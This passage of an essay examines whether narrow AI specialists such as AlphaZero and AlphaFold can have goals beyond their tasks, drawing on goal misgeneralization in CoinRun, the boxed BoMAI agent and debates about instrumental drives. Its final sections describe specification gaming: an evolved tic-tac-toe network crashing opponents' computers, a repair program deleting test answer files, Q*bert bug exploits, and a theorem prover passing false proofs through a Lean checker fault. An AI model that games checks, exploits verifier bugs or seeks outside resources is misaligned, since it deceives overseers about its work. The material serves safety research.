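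They use "energy" loosely, for a function whose values are best near the true shape and tend to track how likely each shape is. *Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins* (2025) also finds evidence for a learned energy function, but says it is unlikely to resemble the natural one except near its low points. That would explain how AlphaFold can rank reasonable candidates well and still keep ATP in a site full of phenylalanine.

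The function also seems to miss some real low points. Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold2 has more to learn about protein energy landscapes*, made more than 280,000 predictions for 93 proteins that switch between two shapes. AlphaFold 2 predicted both shapes for only about a quarter of the proteins, although both had probably been in its training data. Its confidence scores also tended to be lower for correct predictions than for incorrect ones.

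If Roney and Ovchinnikov are right, AlphaFold steers towards a shape that scores well under its learned function, which is the nearest thing it has to a learned goal. The steering ends once AlphaFold outputs the coordinates, and it doesn't extend to what happens in a laboratory or even to the next protein.

### Putting an optimiser around the predictor

People can build a system that pursues an outcome by putting AlphaFold inside a loop. *One-shot Design of Functional Protein Binders with Bindcraft* (Pacesa, Nickel and Schellhaas, 2025) presents a program that designs new proteins to attach to a chosen target. BindCraft starts with a random sequence, and AlphaFold 2 predicts how a protein with that sequence would sit against the target. A design loss then scores the prediction on measures such as confidence and contact between the two proteins.

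As *Structural T‐Cell Receptor Analysis in the Age of Machine Learning* explains, the next step resembles training with one important change. Training adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the loss, while BindCraft leaves θ alone and adjusts the sequence x:

training: θ ← θ − η · ∂L/∂θ
design: x ← x − η · ∂L_design/∂x,

where η sets the size of each step. After many steps, the sequence is one that AlphaFold predicts will bind.

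The goal is in the design loss, which people wrote, and in the loop that keeps reducing it. AlphaFold itself is unchanged. The loop passes the test that AlphaFold fails, because it produces different sequences without any retraining if a researcher changes the target or rewrites the design loss. But it optimizes the predicted score, so it favors sequences that really bind only as far as AlphaFold predicts binding correctly.

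An optimiser like this could exploit AlphaFold's errors, as the adversaries did with KataGo. AlphaFold may wrongly rate some sequences highly, and a search for high ratings will tend to find them. BindCraft has several protections against this. According to *Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design*, BindCraft uses five versions of the AlphaFold network by default, so that a design is less likely to depend on the quirks of one. Another program redesigns the parts of the protein away from the contact surface. A separate AlphaFold model that normally handles single proteins then checks the result, as does PyRosetta, which scores designs with formulas instead of a trained network.

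Laboratory results suggest that the protections work fairly well. In *Protein binders out of the computer*, BindCraft's developers recall that seven of their first nine designs bound to the target. The share of designs that bind has ranged from 10% to 100%, depending on the target. In *Evaluating BindCraft for Generative Design of High-Affinity Peptides*, other researchers used the program to design peptides, which are much shorter chains. BindCraft produced working binders for the cancer-related protein MDM2 and for one site on another protein, WDR5, but none for the PD-1/PD-L1 pair.

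A design can fail for ordinary reasons, so the failures alone don't show exploitation. More direct evidence comes from BoltzDesign1, a similar program built on Boltz-1. Tamarind Bio's *Binder Design*, a company's summary of such tools, reports that BoltzDesign1 succeeded most often when the predictor did not refine its output repeatedly, and suggests that repeated refinement lets misleading sequences develop. This is a second-hand account of one experiment, but it is what we would expect if optimising against a predictor sometimes finds the predictor's mistakes. The Genie 3 paper raises a related concern that programs like BindCraft may beat rival methods partly because they optimise for the same AlphaFold assessment that later filters the designs. Passing that filter is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, and only laboratory tests are independent of AlphaFold.

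BindCraft can act only by changing letters in a sequence, while a general agent with a similar assignment would have more options. In *Response to Blake Richards*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes disputes Richards's claim that no single system could fold proteins, manage traffic and chat about a grandmother's visit. Byrnes thinks that Richards, a neuroscientist, is imagining a fancier AlphaFold. In his view, an AI as general as a competent human, asked to fold proteins without knowing how, would download AlphaFold. If AlphaFold didn't exist, it would read papers and textbooks and try to invent it. Working out what kind of system would solve a problem, and then building it, takes much the same abilities for protein folding as for directing traffic, even though the two tasks have little in common.

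Downloading AlphaFold is a harmless use of outside means. In the same essay, Byrnes gives a less harmless example, similar to Omohundro's bank robbery, in which an AI trying to invent a better solar cell considers stealing money to rent more computing power. Working on solar cells or proteins does not prevent an AI from considering such means. Even if AlphaFold and Byrnes's agent had the same task and the same measure of success, only the agent would look beyond the task for help.

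AlphaFold is strong evidence that a system that isn't an agent can give superhuman answers to a hard scientific question. This supports Drexler's case for building AI as a set of bounded services. But AlphaFold provides almost no evidence about how far the motivations of an agent trained on an equally narrow objective would reach.

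## Could these systems have shown wider goals at all?

AlphaFold makes no choices, AlphaZero can respond only with legal moves, and MuZero's model is reliable mainly for ordinary play. Critics of the argument from specialists say that, because of limits like these, people would have seen nothing unusual whatever training had done. This objection is older than all three systems, and critics mean different things by it.

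### An objection older than AlphaZero

In the early 2010s, members of the online forum LessWrong debated Omohundro's chess robot in a thread called *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?* One participant called Omohundro's argument simply false for chess programs. These programs have a simple goal and play better than any human, yet they show none of the predicted behaviour, and the participant thought they wouldn't "even if given infinite computing power".

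Others answered that chess programs were a poor test because they have few sensors and few actuators (the parts through which a machine acts). One commenter added that they have "no means of modeling anything outside the chessboard". They also cannot modify themselves to support new kinds of modelling. On this view, a chess program could have the same goal as Omohundro's robot and differ only in architecture. A machine with more flexible thinking and a broader "sensory universe" would be more likely to find unintended ways to reach its goal. Another commenter expected that people would probably let a truly superintelligent chess program out of its chess universe themselves.

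The remark about infinite computing power is right about AlphaZero. With unlimited simulations, its search would play perfect chess and do nothing else, because it examines only chess positions. This is evidence against the idea that computing power alone is enough to produce Omohundro's drives. It doesn't weaken his argument, which assumes a robot whose model of the world includes the power cable.

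### The exchange over chess bots

The argument resumed after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *The Problem*, a long statement of its case that superhuman AI would probably cause human extinction. It uses the chess engine Stockfish to illustrate goal-oriented behaviour. Stockfish plays to win whatever its opponent does. If the opponent blocks one plan, it immediately finds another, and it prepares for obstacles many moves ahead. MIRI defines goal-oriented behaviour as persistently changing the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome, whether or not the AI has anything like human desires.

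MIRI's document argues that solving problems over long periods is essentially the same as behaving in a goal-oriented way, so an AI that can complete long tasks in the real world will pursue its targets there as stubbornly as Stockfish pursues checkmate. It does not argue that Stockfish itself is dangerous, and remarks that if goal-orientedness were sufficient for superintelligence, Stockfish would be a superintelligence. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, describes the same example in a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president. They call Stockfish's behaviour "wanting" to win and argue that training a mind to succeed is training it to want.

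A forum post titled *Chess bots do not have goals* objects to this use of words. Its author accepts that a chess program optimises winning, or something close to it, if we consider only legal moves. But the program does not look for extra games to win or protest when an opponent makes an illegal move. Many utility functions look like "trying to win" on the board, but few would still look like that in the wider world, and the author sees no mechanism by which training could select one of those few. Responsible Intelligent Systems had gone further in 2018, arguing that the program has no goals at all and that the only goals involved are its programmers'.

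Some of the post's supporting observations are wrong for particular systems. It says that a chess bot does not know that successive boards come from one game, but AlphaZero's input includes the last eight positions. It also says that bots do not bait weaker opponents, but Leela's odds versions do this very well. They learned it because their training rewarded it, so this exception still fits the post's general view.

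A MIRI staff member who had worked on *The Problem* replied in the comments that chess systems are safe because they have a very small action space, "not because they aren't pursuing goals". An engineer could list every possible output in advance and check that none is likely to kill everyone, but nobody can do that for a general system. The staff member had never heard anyone at MIRI say that enough optimisation would make even a chess bot dangerous, a belief the author attributed to Yudkowsky.

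Counting outputs is a less reliable test than it sounds. AlphaZero's 4,672 moves are easy to check one at a time, but a player who makes 40 moves in a game, with about 30 legal choices each time, has 30⁴⁰, or roughly 10⁵⁹, possible sequences, even without counting the opponent's moves. These sequences are harmless mostly because they go to a chessboard, or to an opponent who treats them as chess. The same few thousand symbols could do a lot of damage if they controlled machinery.

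The author replied with a different criterion, the narrowness of the training environment. A language model trained to play chess would have an enormous range of outputs, but the author predicted that it would still not acquire a desire to win that showed up outside chess. Evidence could settle this disagreement, but not evidence from chess programs. They have both few outputs and a narrow training environment, so the two explanations predict the same behavior, which is the behavior observed so far.

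### Missing actions, inputs and representations

A system can have a wider goal that doesn't show because it lacks the actions to pursue it. Suppose engineers had fed AlphaZero's network pictures of the room during training, and training had somehow left the network with a preference for having the lights on. It could still output only chess moves and an estimate of the game's result. Unless some move happened to affect the lights, people would see only a strong chess program.

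They can also make some wider goals harder to acquire. AlphaZero could not learn the habit of asking for more thinking time because it had no way to ask. That does not rule out an outside goal that appears as a by-product of something else, as the preference for a lit room did in the example.

A system can't learn about the wider world if its inputs contain no information about it. AlphaZero's training positions all came from a simulator and its own moves, so they contained nothing about spectators, electricity or Google. A commenter on *Chess bots do not have goals* similarly argues that AlphaGo would learn almost nothing about an opponent from that opponent's moves. But a system can learn a fact about the outside world if that fact affects the games it trains on. Leela's odds networks learned how human-like players go wrong because those players' mistakes were in the training games.

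For AlphaZero, the lack of inputs also settles what its network can represent. Write the network's activations as

h = f(x),

where x is the board input and f is the trained network with its parameters fixed. Let w be some fact about the room, such as whether an engineer is about to switch off the computer. If w has no connection with x, it has no connection with h either, because the network computes h from x alone. No amount of training can give the network an internal signal that changes when the engineer reaches for the switch. A system that steers towards an outcome needs some internal difference between being closer to it and being further away. Without that difference, the goal is not hidden in the network. It does not exist.

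This proof depends on the system's inputs. If a system does receive information about its surroundings, researchers have to look inside it to find out whether training has preserved that information. Value equivalence explains why a network may keep or drop facts that do not affect its score.

Saying that these systems could not have revealed a wider goal is different from saying that they could not have had one, and the two claims weaken the argument from specialists in different ways. If a system could not have revealed a wider goal even if it had one, we can't tell from its good behaviour whether its disposition is narrow or wide. If it could not have had a wider goal, supporters of the argument are right that its disposition is narrow but wrong about the reason. They attribute the narrowness to the training objective, but the closed design would have produced it anyway.

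Suppose AlphaZero had the same board input and the same moves, but its training objective was much wider than winning: to maximize the number of people who watch the match online. The network might learn to sacrifice pieces, because spectacular games attract viewers. It would still have no representation of viewers and could not want them. Since even a wide objective would have produced a goal confined to chess, AlphaZero's narrow disposition is weak evidence about what narrow objectives do to systems that can perceive more.

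### How much the silence is worth

A short calculation shows how weak the evidence from closed systems is. Let W be the hypothesis that training on a narrow objective tends to give systems wider goals when their design leaves room for them. Let S be the observation that a given specialist has shown no such goal. The probability of W after seeing S is

P(W | S) = P(S | W) · P(W) / [ P(S | W) · P(W) + P(S | not W) · P(not W) ].

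Suppose somebody starts with a probability of 0.30 for W. If W is false, silence is certain. If W is true, a closed specialist like AlphaZero would be silent anyway with probability 0.99, either because it cannot reveal a wider goal or because it cannot form one. Then

P(W | S) = (0.99 × 0.30) / (0.99 × 0.30 + 1 × 0.70) = 0.297 / 0.997 ≈ 0.298.

The observation lowers the probability of W from 0.300 to 0.298. The strength of the evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if W is false divided by its probability if W is true. Here it is 1 / 0.99, or about 1.01.

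Now suppose a system does have a usable channel, a route by which its outputs can affect something outside its task. Suppose also that if W is true, it would still be silent with probability 0.40, perhaps because it never discovered the channel or lacked the skill to use it. Its silence then has a likelihood ratio of 2.5 against W and lowers the probability of W to 0.12 / 0.82, or about 0.146.

Many specialist systems have shown no wider goals, but these results are not independent, because closed designs could keep such goals from appearing in all of them. If fifty closed systems did give independent evidence, the probability under W that none would show a wider goal would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605, and the probability of W would fall to 0.206. Suppose instead that the figure of 0.99 stands for a 99% chance that closed designs leave a wider goal no way to appear, and that in the remaining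 1% every such system would show one. The probability under W that none of the fifty would show a wider goal is then still 0.99, the same as for one system.

| What people observe | Probability of this if W is true | Probability of W afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One silent closed specialist | 0.99 | 0.298 |
| Fifty, if their silences were independent | 0.605 | 0.206 |
| Fifty, with one cause behind every silence | 0.99 | 0.298 |
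| One silent system with a usable channel | 0.40 | 0.146 |

Real specialists are closer to the third row than to the second. Chess, Go and shogi programs built on AlphaZero's method all learn in a simulator that contains only the game, and they choose from a fixed list of moves. Adding a fiftieth program of this kind repeats the observation without testing the explanation. One system that could act outside its task would be better evidence than all of them. That is why people who study these questions are interested in odd cases such as an evolved tic-tac-toe program that could crash its opponents.

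The starting figure of 0.30 and the other figures are only illustrations. A reader who thinks W very unlikely can start at 0.02 and will end at 0.0198 after watching a closed specialist. The calculation shows that the record should barely change the views of either worried or unworried readers. MIRI makes a comparable point about people. You learn nothing about whether somebody would abuse great power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching.

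### What moving a coin revealed

All of this assumes that a trained system's goal can differ from its training objective without anybody noticing. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this happening in CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only points available. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and touching it ended the level.

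The researchers trained agents on 100,000 automatically generated levels for 200 million time steps. The levels varied too much for the agents to succeed by memorising a route. But in every level, the goals "get the coin" and "go to the right" led to the same actions and earned the same 10 points, so the levels provided no evidence about which goal the agent had learned (a likelihood ratio of 1).

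Then the researchers put the coin somewhere else in new levels. The agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin, which its designers had meant it to seek, and ran to the end of the level.

*CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same problem, shows why a success rate alone would have been misleading evidence of an interest in coins. Its standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent that ignored the coin collected it in 55.50%, because the coin often lay in its path. The paper suggests that the 3.63-percentage-point difference may exist only because the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck.

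Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to go after it anywhere. The reward function was the same in all of these runs, but the levels differed in whether they ever separated the coin from the right-hand wall.

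The learning method also matters. The 2023 paper tested an alternative called ACE, which keeps learning in the new levels without any information about reward there. In one situation, the standard agent stayed stuck, but the ACE agent turned back for the coin. So even in a game this simple, the objective alone does not determine the agent's goal.

The standard agent might have learned to head for the wall rather than to "go to the right". Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going through it every time. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall. Across 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those estimates. So the agent's actions followed one substitute for the coin, moving right, while its value estimates followed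 another, the wall. Leela's two outputs differed in a similar way in the forgotten puzzles.

In another of their experiments, an agent earned points for opening chests and needed one key for each chest. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could never use. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory, in the corner of the screen.

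These results confirm one claim in *Chess bots do not have goals*, that many goals are consistent with the same behaviour inside a restricted domain. They fit less well with the paper's suggestion that there may be no simple description of a system's goal once it leaves that domain. "Go to the right" describes the CoinRun agent's behaviour outside its training levels very well.

However, the experiment does not show a goal that extends beyond the game. Walls, keys and directions were all on the screen, and the agents had learned to pursue visible things that had coincided with reward. This supports the view that missing inputs limit which goals a system can learn. It also suggests that a system could learn wider goals if its inputs covered more than the game. If the screen had shown the operator's approval beside the coin in every level, approval would have been as good a candidate for the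 agents' goal as the right-hand wall.

### Does training remove what it does not need?

Supporters of the argument from specialists can answer that the closed design does not fully explain why these systems are narrow. *Chess bots do not have goals* argues that any neurons a network uses to represent the real world are unavailable for chess, and "therefore a waste of compute". If so, training itself makes systems narrow, and AlphaZero would learn to ignore the images from a camera if it were given one.

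This is probably right about a camera that shows nothing useful, at least if the network has little capacity to spare. A commenter on the post cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that AlphaGo had 8.2 million parameters, and doubts that a complicated picture of the world could fit into so few. Such narrowness would be a result of training, so it would give the argument from specialists some of the support that the closed systems cannot provide.

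But the pressure is weak when capacity is plentiful, and training does not remove everything it could. The agent that chased the keys in its inventory had kept a useless response to part of the screen, because that response had rarely, if ever, reduced its reward in training. The forgotten puzzles show something similar in a much stronger player.

The larger difficulty is that learning facts about the real world wastes a program's capacity only if those facts do not help it win, just as a model of the small grid world could leave out the lamp only while the lamp had no effect on the score. If the camera showed the opponent's face, and opponents who frowned were more likely to make a mistake on their next move, using some neurons to read faces would help a chess program win. Detecting that the computer was running short of memory would also help, if the program could do something about it.

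The reply therefore succeeds only where nothing outside the task affects the score. It supports a weaker conclusion than that of the argument from specialists, namely that a narrow objective and a closed environment together tend to produce a narrow system. The record of specialists gives no reason to think that a narrow objective is enough without a closed environment.

### Can a narrow desire produce a wide one?

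Jebari and Lundborg (2019), in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, give a philosophical reason to think that AlphaZero must stay narrow. They define a desire as a disposition to take whatever actions the agent believes are likely to bring about some outcome. They call a desire "productive" to the extent that it can direct behaviour in many situations. A rabbit's desire to satisfy its hunger is productive because, when the rabbit believes there is salad nearby, it produces a desire to eat the salad.

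Jebari and Lundborg argue that AlphaZero's desire is to organise the pieces on a digital chessboard into a winning position. From this it can derive a desire to move a pawn from d2 to d3, but no desire unrelated to chess. An agent can pick up new beliefs by observing the world, but new desires have to come from its existing desires or from some outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection. An AI that wanted to make paper clips could come to want to beat AlphaZero at chess if it believed that winning would help, but AlphaZero could not come to want paper clips, however good at chess it became. Jebari and Lundborg conclude that a specialised agent cannot turn into a general one by improving itself.

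This claim seems correct about the trained AlphaZero, because its parameters are fixed and more search only improves its chess. It also counters the common story that an AI will spontaneously start to care about the world once it becomes clever enough.

It shows much less about what training does. *Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on Artificial Superintelligence* asks how an AI could get its first desire if desires come only from earlier ones, and answers that they can arise in two ways. A system can work out that something would serve a desire it already has, or training can change the system itself. An AI that learns the strategy game StarCraft begins with random parameters and no desires, and ends up wanting to win because training has adjusted those parameters. Whether this is an outside influence depends on whether we count the training process as part of the agent. Jebari and Lundborg allow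 for outside influences, so their conclusion still holds. But the argument from specialists is about training, and their conclusion doesn't limit how wide the desires produced by training can be.

Jebari and Lundborg's description of AlphaZero's desire also relies on a kind of evidence that these specialized systems cannot provide. They deny that AlphaZero wants to win chess matches, because if it did, it would try to persuade people to play against it, "given adequate beliefs about the world". But AlphaZero has no beliefs about people and no way of speaking to them, so it would recruit nobody whichever desire it had. We therefore cannot use its failure to recruit opponents to decide which description is right.

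A more basic problem comes from their definition, under which a desire disposes an agent to take whatever actions it believes will bring about the desired outcome. A program could have exactly the desire they attribute to AlphaZero and also believe that closing other software on the computer would let it search further and reach a winning position. It would then be disposed to close that software, a means outside the game, even though its desire is as narrow as before. How productive a desire is therefore depends on the agent's beliefs and available actions as well as on the desire.

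They consider a related objection in which a robotic lawn mower learns that sticks get in its way and starts wanting to remove the tree that drops them. They answer that people overestimate what such machines want. A robot vacuum cleaner follows much more specific instructions, such as turning at a random angle when it bumps into something, even though it seems to want a clean room. That is a good answer for a machine that follows simple rules, but it does not cover one that compares the outcomes of its actions, as Omohundro's robot does and as AlphaZero's search does within chess.

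*Artificial superintelligence and its limits* also describes a machine called Iron Ore AI, which has a broad desire to produce iron but so few beliefs and so little intelligence that its makers take it for a specialist. As it learns more, it discovers ore under human settlements and plans to remove the settlements. Jebari and Lundborg set the case aside because they think nobody is likely to build such a machine by mistake. But it is the most important case for anyone trying to draw conclusions from good behaviour. A commenter on the reply asks how to tell AlphaZero from an Iron Ore AI in advance, and complains that the paper offers no way except trying them.

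Their argument is therefore a fair reason to doubt that a specialist system, once trained, will develop goals beyond its task on its own. But it gives no reason to expect that a system will avoid using things outside its task to achieve the goal it already has, once it knows about those things and can affect them.

### The agent in the sealed room

The remaining reply starts from an agent that does know about the outside world. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a theoretical agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), that could learn any task at least as well as a human and would still have no use for power outside its room.

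BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types back text and a reward between 0 and 1. BoMAI acts in episodes and chooses its actions to maximise the total reward for the current episode only. To leave, the operator presses a button that ends the episode and then opens the door, and any remaining steps earn 0. BoMAI's rewards for the episode are therefore fixed before anything it has printed can affect the outside world.

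Suppose an episode has 100 steps, and useful work earns 0.7 points per step. After step 60, BoMAI sees a way to persuade the operator to leave and give it control of a bank. BoMAI keeps working, because opening the door would end the episode, losing it the remaining 40 × 0.7 = 28 points before it could gain anything from the bank. An agent that also cared about the next 1,000 episodes, and expected the bank to raise its reward in each from 70 to 100, would lose the same 28 points but gain 30,000. The two agents could have the same knowledge and persuasive skill.

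Cohen and colleagues point out that a sufficiently advanced agent in this position would infer that the outside world exists without observing it directly. The agent could also affect that world through the operator, who will eventually leave the room. None of the three limits on AlphaZero explains why BoMAI leaves the outside world alone. BoMAI is therefore a counterexample to the idea that only ignorance or a lack of actions can keep a capable system within its task.

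The design has a weakness that resembles the problem in CoinRun. The agent has to learn what its reward depends on, and it could model the reward as depending on what the operator types or on what the computer stores in a certain memory cell. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit every observation. An agent that learned the second model might have a reason to trick the operator into starting a process outside that later changes the cell.

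The researchers give the agent an initial bias against such models. A model's initial weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the amount of memory the model needs to simulate events during an episode and β is a number between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, a model that needs 20 more memory cells than another starts with about a millionth of the weight. Keeping track of the outside world during an episode should take extra memory, so models that make current rewards depend on it should get less weight. Cohen and colleagues prove that as β approaches 0, the probability that the agent eventually settles permanently on harmless models approaches 1.

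The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate harmful model needs more memory than the true model. In support, the researchers report that memory use rose with environment size among above-average agents on a public leaderboard, but they treat this only as a proof of concept. BoMAI would also need impossible amounts of computing power, and the theorem describes only its eventual behaviour. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), which presents the same agent, makes only informal claims about its behaviour before that point. It suggests that an agent will be unambitious as long as it believes no reward follows after the door opens.

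AlphaZero's objective, like BoMAI's, has a short horizon, since it stops at the end of one game. Power that arrived after checkmate would be worthless to a player that cared only about the current result. But extra computing power during the game would help, and on an ordinary computer a program with enough knowledge and access might be able to get it. This is why BoMAI needs its sealed room as well as its short horizon.

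BoMAI also has a short horizon because its designers defined it as an agent that maximises the reward of the current episode. A trained system, by contrast, has to learn how far ahead to care. If nothing it does in one training episode can affect the next, an agent that wants reward only in the current episode and an agent that wants as much reward as possible over its lifetime will act in the same way and score the same, so training could produce either. They would behave differently only when an action in one episode could bring a reward in another, just as the two goals in CoinRun led to different behaviour when somebody moved the coin.

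## Narrow optimisers that had a route out of their task

A few systems with objectives as narrow as AlphaZero's also had a way for their outputs to affect something beyond the task. Several came from evolutionary algorithms, which score a population of candidate programs and build the next generation from altered copies of the best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) contains 32 first-hand stories about such algorithms, chosen from 90 submissions. The stories were selected for surprise, so they show what can happen but not how often.

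### Winning by exhausting memory

In 1997, students in a graduate AI class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. Most searched ahead through possible moves. One was a neural network produced by an evolutionary algorithm that favoured winning networks. It received a representation of the board and output its next move.

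The network's output units used an exponential function, so it could place moves over a wide range of squares. If a coordinate is eᵃ, where a is the signal reaching the output unit, raising a from 3 to 12 shifts the move from about 20 squares away to about 163,000. An opponent that stored the board as a full grid would need 163,000² squares, or about 26 gigabytes at one byte each, far more memory than a student's computer had in 1997. The opponents enlarged their boards to include such distant moves, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited, so the algorithm favoured networks that opened with one.

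This comes close to the behaviour that the commenter on Shah's essay said nobody had seen, a game program shutting down other software to win. But the network's only input was the board, so nothing inside it could respond to the amount of memory in an opponent's computer, just as nothing in AlphaZero's network can respond to an engineer reaching for the off switch. The algorithm copied whichever networks had won, so a network could come to play the distant move without representing why it worked.

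Lehman and colleagues also describe GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by evolving changes to its code. A candidate repair scores well if it passes many tests. In one set of experiments, the tests compared a candidate's output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted those files when it ran, and the faulty test then gave perfect scores to it and all the others. Because they all benefited equally, deleting files gave a candidate no particular advantage in selection. The deletion looks more like an accident that didn't lower the candidate's score, whereas the distant move in tic-tac-toe became a stable tendency because it kept winning matches.

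### Circuits that used their surroundings

Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported a hardware example in 2002. They used an evolutionary algorithm to connect transistors into an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal of its own. The algorithm scored each circuit on the signal at its output, regardless of where that signal came from. Some high-scoring circuits used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial to pick up radio waves from nearby computers, and amplified those waves instead of generating an oscillation.

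Here the room influenced the circuit. The circuit depended on the computers much as Omohundro's robot depends on its power cable, but it could not represent that dependence or act on it. If somebody had switched the computers off, the signal would have disappeared, and the circuit would have done nothing to prevent it.

Adrian Thompson's earlier experiment, which Lehman and colleagues also describe, shows how hard it can be to say where a system's task ends. Thompson evolved the connections in a reconfigurable chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations, the circuit did this perfectly, but only on that particular chip and at the laboratory's temperature. When Thompson disabled components that were not connected to the main circuit, performance fell. They had apparently been affecting the circuit through electromagnetic coupling, which could influence its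 score because the algorithm tested the physical chip rather than the circuit diagram.

### The bug in Q*bert

In the Atari game Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms while avoiding enemies. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used a simple evolutionary method to train a network of about 1.7 million parameters to play it. The network received the last four processed screen images and chose joystick movements. Its objective was to maximise the game's score.

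At each step, the method creates 798 copies of the network, adds random noise εⱼ to the parameters of each, and lets each copy play. It then ranks the copies by score and moves the parameters towards the best 50:

θ ← θ + σ · Σ wⱼ εⱼ,

where σ sets the size of the step and the weights wⱼ depend only on rank. The best copy has a weight of about 8.2%, the second about 6.8% and the fiftieth about 0.02%. The score enters the calculation only through this ranking, so points from a programming error count for as much as points from good play.

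One player trained on Q*bert stopped trying to complete the level and repeatedly jumped off the platform to lure an enemy to its death. According to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the player lost a life each time but earned enough points to get it back. Lehman and colleagues attribute the trick to a known bug that keeps the game from counting the lost life. Another player found a bug that even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know about. It completed the first level and then jumped around seemingly at random. The game failed to move on to the second level, the platforms blinked, and the score climbed to nearly a million, compared with a previous best of about 24,000.

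Small changes in the starting conditions often stopped the trick from working. The same network scored low in 22 of 30 test games, and its average score was 263,242 with a standard deviation of 433,050. The other two training runs with the same settings averaged 16,673 and 5,137. The network seems to have learned a sequence of moves that sometimes triggers the bug, rather than a general method for triggering it.

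This is a weaker case than the tic-tac-toe program because nothing outside the game changed. The network went beyond only what its designers understood the game to be. Its input did not show which points were intended, and nothing in its training encouraged it to make that distinction.

### Proofs that Lean failed to reject

A more recent specialist, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language whose software checks each step. Lean has a small trusted core, the kernel, and a larger front end that translates what people write into a form the kernel can check. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, one with 671 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. In the reinforcement learning stage, a proof earned a reward of 1 if Lean verified it and 0 otherwise.

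Ren and colleagues reported that the large model solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems. The small model solved 13 that the large model did not, often with an unusual technique involving `Cardinal.toNat`, a function that converts the size of a set into an ordinary number. They discussed this under the heading of skill discovery.

The day after the release, users of the Lean community's chat forum noticed that two example proofs from the small model did not seem to prove anything. They traced the cause in the thread *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025). Both proofs used `apply?`, a command that searches Lean's library for a useful result. If the search fails, the command fills the gap with a placeholder that Lean normally flags as unfinished. But in Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used, the warning disappeared if the proof also contained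 certain expressions, including some with `Cardinal.toNat`. Lean then reported no error and never sent the theorem to the kernel.

*DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (Rute, 2025) emphasises that the fault was in Lean's front end. Newer versions of Lean had already fixed it. A routine command that lists a theorem's assumptions would have exposed the false proofs, because it would have shown that the theorem did not exist.

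Forum members found three false proofs of this kind. Two were the ones from PutnamBench, and the third was from miniF2F, a collection of mostly school-level competition problems. The false proofs had little effect on the published results.

| Result | First report | After checking |
|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench, large model | 49 of 658 | 47 of 657 |
| PutnamBench, further problems from the small model | 13 | Several relied on the fault |
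| Released miniF2F proofs | 439 | 438 |

The count changed from 49 to 47 because two of the problems had been mistranslated into Lean in a way that made them much too easy, not because of the fault. All 49 proofs passed an independent check in June 2025. In a later revision of its paper, DeepSeek acknowledged that the small model had exploited the fault but said the behaviour was absent from the large model's outputs. However, one forum member inferred from changes in the tables that the large model had written the false miniF2F proof. *ProofGate*, an audit of released proofs, found that the remaining 438 miniF2F proofs all pass the kernel's checks.

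DeepSeek's earlier prover had relied on Lean's warning messages to judge proofs, and one of its developers expected that the new one did too. If so, a false proof that suppressed the warnings would have earned the full reward. The training method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same theorem. In its usual form, the push towards attempt i is proportional to

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

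DeepSeek generated 32 attempts per theorem. If 16 attempts succeed with valid proofs, each has an advantage of A = (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 1. If one false proof passes and the other 31 attempts fail, the false proof has A = (1 − 0.031) / 0.174 ≈ 5.6. Training therefore reinforces a trick unusually strongly when it works and every other attempt fails.

The small model is a language model trained on a lot of Lean code, so it may represent more about Lean than the tic-tac-toe network did about memory. But its behaviour does not suggest that it understood the fault. In the thread that Jiang started, Jason Rute pointed out that the model could have "solved" every problem this way, yet `apply?` appeared in only one of the 439 miniF2F proofs. Another participant suggested that training had not continued long enough for the model to use the trick widely. A third noted that a model would need to write the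 command only once, by chance, for training to start reinforcing it.

*Potential tactic bug* (Gittis, 2025) describes a prover whose success rate on miniF2F jumped to 99.83% during training. All its proofs used the same bug, which was in a different part of Lean's tools.

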